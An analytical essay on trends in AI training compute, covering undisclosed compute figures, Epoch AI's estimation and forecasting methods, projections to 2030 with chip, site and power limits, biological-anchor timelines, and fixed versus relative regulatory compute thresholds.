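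A series that counts only pretraining compute cannot help settle a disagreement over why capability has recently improved faster. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each roughly doubled their rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's speed-up coincided with its first reasoning models, so Anthropic's might be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI's help with research.

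Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs and serving users. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. The 2024 figure rests on the assumption that OpenAI spreads the cost of its research chips over two years. If the period is four years, the 2024 figure is $7 billion and the increase is much smaller, but spending still rose.

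Some of this experimental work is hard to express in FLOP. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* distinguishes the total number of operations from hardware capacity, the number of operations a developer can perform per second. Some improvements require training large models, which takes a great many operations. Others take very few, but researchers need a large cluster to develop them.

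Synthetic data raises a different problem, because a large model can generate training data for a smaller one. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, never releases it, and uses its output to train a public model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The public model's final run is one-eleventh of the combined total. Epoch AI accepts that it is hard to say which figure is right. Including the teacher's compute makes sense for measuring what it took to produce the public model, but if ten models were trained on the same teacher's output, an analyst would count the same operations ten times. Dario Amodei has said that no larger or more expensive model played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that model's lead did not come from a larger teacher.

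The compute figure for the final training run also excludes the computation a model uses when it answers. Writing one token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses at least 30 times as much. Its score may rise substantially with no change in training compute. On a chart of scores against training compute, this looks like a more efficient training method, although the developer has shifted some of the computation from training to use.

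### How little developers disclose

Developers usually keep even pretraining compute secret. Epoch AI's 2025 list contains 33 models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP. Eight of them, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure. Nine have estimates that Epoch AI labels "high-precision", and none of those nine came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI found another 22 models that may or may not reach the threshold.

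When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI can sometimes estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating scores to training compute in models whose compute is known, and uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median across tests. Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out known models one at a time, and the average error was a factor of 2.2 (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.0). The method is least accurate for unusually efficient models. DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 4.6 × 10^24. If Anthropic trains more efficiently than other developers, the method will also overestimate Claude's training compute. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models, which include most models now at the frontier, because their scores also depend on how much they compute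 while answering.

An estimate of training compute can be too uncertain to show whether a model set a record, as with Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the likely size of other models of its generation. When Opus 4 came out in May 2025, xAI's Grok-3 held the known record at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset above 10^26. Opus 4 was clearly smaller if Epoch AI's probable range is right. But the estimate is labeled "speculative", which allows an error of 30x in either direction, or anything from 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27. Treating this as a 90% interval, with normal error on a logarithmic scale, gives Opus 4 about a 30% chance of having been larger than Grok-3.

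On these figures, Grok 4 beat Grok-3 for the record by only about 9%, but Epoch AI's estimates can be off by a factor of 3 even when they carry its best label, "confident". The table lists the main candidates for the largest run since 2025, with the Claude models for comparison.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements |
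| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative comparison with other models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's largest known run |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | Forum estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 | Calculated from reported chips and days |
| Most other Claude models | 2026 | Below 10^26 | Anthropic's statement |

Grok 4 is therefore the largest training run for which Epoch AI has enough information to publish a figure, but at least two later models may have passed it.

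### Which sample secrecy damages most

Secrecy does the most harm to a series that tracks only the largest training run. Suppose the largest run grows 5x a year, with one new record each year for seven years, and the developers of the last two keep their compute secret. The largest known run then appears to stay the same size for two years, and a trend line fitted to all seven years rises only 3.2x a year. An analyst who fits only the five disclosed records will get the right slope but will have no data for the last two years.

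Missing compute figures distort a sample of milestone systems less than a series of record-setting models. For example, if a sample has 98 systems spread evenly over 12 years and compute grows 4.5x a year, removing five final-year systems that each used about 30 times as much compute as the trend predicts lowers the measured rate only to about 4.1x. The error would grow if developers withheld figures year after year. Tracking the top 10 models is more robust than tracking records but less robust than using a milestone sample. If one model is missing, the eleventh takes its place, but only a few companies train the top models, and several of them now publish no compute figures.

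Nondisclosure by developers affects capability records least, since anyone with access to a model can test it without knowing how much compute was used to train it. These records still omit unreleased models, such as Anthropic's internal model from November 2026, which scored 186.3 on the company's own index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2.

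## What each measure predicts, and how its predictions have fared

Forecasters project training compute several years ahead by extending its growth rate, and some of these forecasts can now be checked. The largest runs of 2023 and 2025 were close to the size implied by growth of 4x to 5x a year. But no known run has set a record since July 2025, either because developers stopped enlarging their runs at that pace or because they stopped disclosing them.

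### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Extending a trend takes one multiplication:

forecast = starting compute × (growth per year)^(years elapsed)

In Epoch AI's data through June 2020, just after GPT-3 came out, training compute grew 3.2x a year for milestone systems and 6.9x a year for top-10 models. The table applies both rates to GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Date | Forecast at 3.2x a year (FLOP) | Forecast at 6.9x a year (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) |
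|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 8 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^25 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 |
| December 2023 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 |
| July 2025 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 |
| September 2026 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^28 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 |

GPT-4 used 2.6 times as much compute as the milestone rate predicted and less than a third of what the top-10 rate predicted. It also falls outside the range of forecasts given by each rate's 90% interval. The top of the milestone interval (3.8x) gives 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, which is too low, and the bottom of the top-10 interval (5.9x) gives 4.4 × 10^25, which is too high. However, those intervals cover only the uncertainty in the slope, and a single model can lie well off an accurate trend line. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute could also be wrong by more than either forecast was.

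The top-10 rate was too high because it averaged the faster growth before the slowdown of about 2018 with the slower growth after it. The milestone rate was too low partly because it describes average systems but was used here to predict the largest one. It was also about to rise, since milestone systems released after mid-2020 used more compute than the old trend implied.

Extrapolating at the geometric mean of the rates, 4.7x a year, would have given a forecast of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, which was almost exactly right. No theory justified using the mean, but averaging forecasts that err in opposite directions often works.

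Epoch AI judged the range from 3x to 7x a year to be reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. That standard is generous, because the low and high forecasts for March 2023 differ almost ninefold. Epoch AI also showed that growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 gives 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP for December, and these ranges include both models. But GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were in the data that produced the 4x to 5x range, so this agreement doesn't test a forecast.

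Other published growth rates were much less accurate. OpenAI's 2018 trend of 11.5x a year would have put the largest training run of March 2023 at 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, 14 times too high. The 2.3x a year that Sevilla and colleagues found for large-scale models would have put it at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's compute.

### From Gemini Ultra to Grok 4

In May 2024, Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as the baseline for future growth in training compute. Growth at that rate from Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 would reach 4.5 × 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a growth rate of 4.3x a year.

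This is the best result any of these forecasts has had, but 19 months is a short time. Even the 2020 rates, restarted from Gemini Ultra, would have come within about a factor of two of Grok 4. Which forecast looks best also depends on the month chosen. Epoch AI puts Grok-3, from February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The recommended range implied 2.6 × 10^26 to 3.4 × 10^26 for that month, so the old top-10 rate of 6.9x, which gives 5 × 10^26, would have looked better.

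The figure for Grok 4 is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, where an H100-hour is one hour of work by one H100, the Nvidia chip that xAI used. Epoch AI made the estimate by scaling up what was known about Grok 3 according to xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore implies 57% utilisation, above the 30–50% typical of large runs. If xAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic, utilisation would be only 29%. At 30–50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the same chip-hours give 2.6 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and growth since Gemini Ultra falls to 2.9–3.9x a year.

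### The missing record of 2026

If the largest training runs had kept growing 4x to 5x a year after Grok 4, they would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 to 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Less formal evidence suggests that GPT-6 Astra, and perhaps Claude Mythos 5, used more compute. The highest figure for either is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is about half of what 4x growth implies and would mean growth of 2.3x a year since Grok 4.

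Missing data could plausibly explain the pattern in the public series, which would look the same if developers had kept setting records in secret. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4x a year through 2025, roughly as fast as the largest training runs had been growing. According to a footnote, Epoch AI has had limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025.

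OpenAI had enough chips for a larger run. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, about half the 16-bit peak, they could perform 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A run of the predicted size would have used 40–50% of that, leaving the rest for customers and experiments.

But those chips were spread across many sites. In March 2026 the largest data centre in the world, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the equivalent of 690,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. On the same assumptions it could perform about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A run that kept to the trend would have needed the entire site for that long. Engineers can spread a run over several sites, but so far they have done so only for models smaller than those at the frontier.

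Developers also had reasons to wait. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted by Transformer that a company needs to be sure its algorithms are right before committing to a long pretraining run. The experiments that test those algorithms use chips that could otherwise go to a record run.

Some of the apparent slowdown may be due to a product delay. xAI planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not appeared by early December, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Elon Musk initially described a model with 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 4. In April he said that xAI was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion, but did not say which would become Grok 5. In November he suggested that Grok 5 might be two or three months away.

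If training data grows in proportion to parameters, and the model uses the same share of its parameters on each token, compute rises with the square of model size. On that basis, the smaller model would take very roughly 2 × 10^27 FLOP and the larger one 5.6 × 10^27. A release in February 2027 would then mean growth since Grok 4 of 2.4x a year with the smaller model or 4.5x with the larger. One company's choice of which model to release could therefore determine whether growth in the record appears to have slowed or stayed on trend.

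A real slowdown in the final runs of released models seems more likely than not, because even generous estimates for the candidates are below the trend. But a delay of about a year is too short to establish a new growth rate. The delay has already made the failed forecast from the 2020 milestone rate look accurate. That forecast was too low by a factor of four in July 2025, but its figure for September 2026 is almost exactly Grok 4's compute.

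### Three projections to 2030

Small differences in growth rates become large ones over five years. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, the three rates in the table give these results:

| Growth per year | Largest run in July 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3x (large-scale models, 2015–2022) | 3.2 × 10^28 | 64 |
| 4x (bottom of Epoch AI's recommended range) | 5.1 × 10^29 | 1,024 |
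| 5x (top of that range, and the current trend for language models) | 1.6 × 10^30 | 3,125 |

The highest projection is nearly 50 times the lowest. The projections also depend on the starting point. If Grok 4 was still the largest run in December 2026 and growth then resumed at 4x a year, the largest run of July 2030 would take 7 × 10^28 FLOP, a seventh of the figure in the table. A 17-month pause lowers the 2030 projection about as much as permanently cutting the growth rate from 4x to 2.7x a year.

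### Chips, buildings and time

The projections extend a trend line and don't account for whether anyone could carry out the runs. The runs are physically limited by how many chips manufacturers sell, how many fit in one place, and how long a run can usefully last.

Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the total stock of chips will eventually grow at the same rate. If the computing power used for a single training run grows 5x a year, its share of the world's chips would then have to double each year.

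The largest training runs now use a tiny share of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, data centres were running the equivalent of about 16 million H100s, which together could have supplied Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours in about 15 hours. If the stock grows 2.5x a year, all the world's AI chips would need 11 days in mid-2030 to complete a run on the 4x trend and about a month for one on the 5x trend. Spread over nine months, the larger run would occupy about an eighth of all AI chips, which would be an extraordinary but possible commitment to one model.

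Companies would hit a financial limit first. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power faster than the industry as a whole, which they can do only until they hold most of the industry's computing power. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, 4x growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

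The size of a single site has been less of a constraint. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3x a year. That rate comes from only ten data points, several of which are expansions of the same few sites. Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations that added plausible errors to the capacities and dates, and the resulting growth rates ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

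Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, holds the record for largest site, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI doesn't expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027. Growth should then return to trend, with Meta's Hyperion reaching 3.7 million by January 2028. But the largest site may not be the largest training cluster, because Colossus 2 also supplies computing power to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors.

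Longer training runs account for much of the difference between growth in sites and growth in compute. Epoch AI found from 38 models that the time frontier language models spend in training has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Multiplying that by the 3.3x annual growth in sites gives 4.6x a year, close to the observed growth in compute.

Runs cannot go on getting longer, because chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way. A competitor who starts later with better technology can finish on the same day with a better model. Suppose technology improves at a continuous rate g per year. For a fixed finishing date, a run of length T must start T years earlier, so it delivers

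useful compute ∝ T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3x more efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35x as much performance per dollar. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

On current trends, runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else sped up, growth would then fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could compensate by using more chips, in larger clusters or across several sites. The formula also assumes a developer cannot upgrade a run once it has started. Epoch AI thinks engineers could add newly bought chips partway through, which would weaken part of the case for short runs.

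Together, the limits on site size and run length set a rough ceiling. A nine-month run using all of Hyperion from January 2028 would perform about 4.4 × 10^28 FLOP by that autumn, again assuming 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100 equivalent. The 4x trend reaches 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP by then, and the 5x trend reaches 9.3 × 10^28. A developer could therefore stay on the 4x trend with a single site only by using all of the world's largest data centre for one run for the longest sensible time, and would have to combine sites to stay on the 5x trend.

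Electricity may set a tighter limit by 2030. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its median scenario that compute for the largest run grows 4.6x a year, which leads to a $200 billion cluster by 2030. Training all the notable models in that scenario would take about 50 gigawatts, roughly half the power that Epoch AI expects all AI to use worldwide. An earlier draft assumed a $300 billion cluster, but Epoch AI lowered the figure because it implied an unreasonably high demand for power. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion once developers finish the clusters already under construction.

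### The 2022 projection and the biological anchors

Some forecasters have extended compute trends much further to estimate when developers might be able to train transformative AI, which would change the world as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra proposed six "biological anchors", estimates of the compute that such training might require. They range from the computation in one human upbringing to that in the whole of evolution. In 2022 Epoch AI compared the anchors with its trend for milestone systems, whose training compute was then doubling every six months.

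It did not assume that the trend would last. Spending on compute cannot outgrow the economy forever, so Epoch AI assumed that growth would eventually revert to the pace of Moore's law, a doubling about every 20 months. It repeated Carey's 2018 calculation of how long developers could afford the faster trend, using its own growth rate, and got three scenarios:

| Scenario | Time for compute to become ten times cheaper | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
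|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 18 years | 5% |

The change from fast to slow growth is gradual. At each date, the growth rate is a weighted geometric mean:

growth rate = (fast rate)^w × (Moore's-law rate)^(1 − w)

w = e^(−(year − 2022)² / (2 × (reversion year − 2022)²))

The weight w starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0. Epoch AI describes it as one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives e^(−1/2), or 0.61. With a weight of 0.61, compute would double about every 9.6 months at that date instead of every 11.

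Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths. The median of the six anchors, about 10^34.4 FLOP, became reachable in August 2046, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060. The lowest anchor became reachable in August 2030 and the highest in May 2072. Epoch AI called these dates projections rather than predictions because they extend past trends and don't reflect what it expected to happen.

So far the largest training runs have grown faster than projected. The projection for 2025 was 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. On 1 January the largest known run was still Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25, which was within that range. In February Grok-3 used more than three times as much compute as the top of the range. By July Grok 4 had reached the bottom of the range for 2030, 5.1 × 10^26.

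The assumption about Moore's law matters a lot. If compute had kept doubling every six months from the projected 2025 figure, it would have passed the median anchor around 2039 instead of 2046. The choice of models matters at least as much. Starting from Grok 4, the largest run would reach the median anchor in 2036 if compute grows 5x a year, in 2038 at 4x, and in 2046 at 2.3x.

The projection also leaves out improvements in algorithms. If compute grew 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year from Grok 4 onwards, effective compute would grow 12x a year and pass the median anchor in about 2032. Nobody knows whether efficiency can improve that fast for so long, or whether the anchors measure the right thing. Those two uncertainties affect the date more than whether compute doubles every five months or every six.

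### Does faster compute growth bring powerful AI nearer?

Many readers of OpenAI's 2018 analysis took the steep growth in compute as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that it could just as easily mean they would arrive later. People had already seen how much AI had improved, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each increase in compute must have produced less improvement than they thought. Faster growth is also harder to sustain, so progress might soon slow down, and at a disappointing level.

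For example, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. Suppose that growth in compute caused all of this rise, and that developers can afford only another thousandfold increase in compute.

| If compute has grown | Points gained per tenfold increase | Years until a thousandfold increase | Total further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 20 | 4.3 | 60 points |
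| 2.3x a year | 39 | 8.3 | 116 points |

In both rows, improvement can continue at 14 points a year until the money runs out. With the faster input trend, it runs out in half the time.

Garfinkel noted that people usually read such trends pessimistically in other fields. Spending on drug research has risen exponentially while the rate of drug discovery has stayed steady, and the pharmaceutical industry treats this as a problem. Anyone who reads the AI trend differently should be able to explain why.

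One possible explanation is that some fixed amount of compute is enough for transformative AI, as assumed in the biological anchors approach. Faster growth in compute would then bring transformative AI sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. Garfinkel accepted this reasoning but thought it required three things that are hard to establish together: a sound estimate of the amount, a forecast that developers will reach it before growth stalls, and evidence that reaching it would be nearly sufficient.

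The argument is strongest when the only evidence about the value of compute is how much AI has improved over time. It is weaker if researchers can measure that value separately, by training models of different sizes with the same methods and comparing them. This establishes the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, so a higher growth rate does mean faster progress. Researchers had little evidence of this kind in 2018 and have much more now, though the best models of 2026 differ in so many other ways that the effect of compute is hard to isolate.

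The same reasoning applies when compute growth slows. If the largest run has barely grown since July 2025 while capability records have kept rising, compute in the final run explains less of recent progress than it used to. In that case, the flat compute record is a poor reason to expect capability to level off.

Garfinkel added that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects. Those projects matter most if progress depends on what the least constrained team can do. If it depends instead on how much compute a typical talented researcher has, the growth of the largest runs is a poor guide to progress, and a broader sample would be better.

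### Fixed and relative thresholds in law

The legal thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53 are fixed, so they cover more models every year as compute grows.

The number of models above an older threshold, 10^23 FLOP, has grown quickly. Only 11 models exceeded it in 2020. Epoch AI had found 81 by 2024, and in May 2025 it knew of at least 324 that probably exceeded it. A rule based on that threshold would have gone from covering a handful of leading systems to covering hundreds of fairly ordinary ones.

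Two studies from spring 2025 project how many models will exceed higher compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, first estimates the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1x a year in the median case. It then divides the share used for training among models according to how far each is below the largest run. The other study, by Epoch AI, starts from investment in the largest run and the number of notable models released each year.

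| Projection | Threshold | Date | Median number of models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |
| Kumar and Manning | A tenth of the largest run | Each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |
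| Epoch AI | A tenth of the largest run | 2030 | 11 | 3–56 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one. The two studies agree fairly well, although Epoch AI's median forecast has the number of models above 10^26 FLOP passing 80 about a year earlier.

The number of models near the largest run stays steady because very large runs use most of the compute. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra accounted for about 90% of all the compute used to train notable models, and Gemini Ultra alone accounted for 37%. The other 53% was enough to train at most about 14 more models in that range, since each would need at least a tenth of Gemini Ultra's compute. If these shares stay the same as total compute grows, models near the frontier will get larger, but their number can't increase much.

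That depends on how concentrated the industry remains. When Kumar and Manning checked their method against past years, they let the largest run take from 5% to 50% of each year's training compute. At most two developers could do a run of that size at 50%, and as many as 20 could at 5%. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to compete at the top. In Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, where many do, there are 56 models near the frontier in 2030.

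The projections also depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training. European guidelines count a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. As developers put more compute into post-training, more modified versions will meet that test, so a regulator could face more models than either study projects.

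Epoch AI tested its approach on past data. Its projections of the number of new models above four high compute thresholds in 2024 were off by an average of 5 when they used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when they used data up to 2019. Its median projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 may prove less accurate. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had estimated that only Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 were above that level. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than that. The true number is probably below 30, but secrecy makes it impossible to count.

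In 2026, California's fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP missed several of the most capable models, although the worry in 2025 had been that it would soon cover too many. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, Grok 4, would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of California's. California's threshold will cover more models than this relative one only when the largest run passes 10^27 FLOP.

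One weakness of a relative threshold is that, as it rises, it stops covering models that are no less dangerous than before. GPT-4 was the largest training run in the world in March 2023, but by July 2025 Grok 4's was about 24 times larger, and GPT-4 would have fallen well outside the rule. Better algorithms make this worse, because a developer can match GPT-4's abilities with less compute every year.

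Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest training run. If the largest is Grok 4's, the cutoff is 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the rule covers GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 × 10^25. If GPT-6 Astra took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the cutoff is 1.3 × 10^26 and GPT-4.5 is exempt. Developers would have to report their training compute to regulators, at least in confidence, before regulators could apply such a rule.
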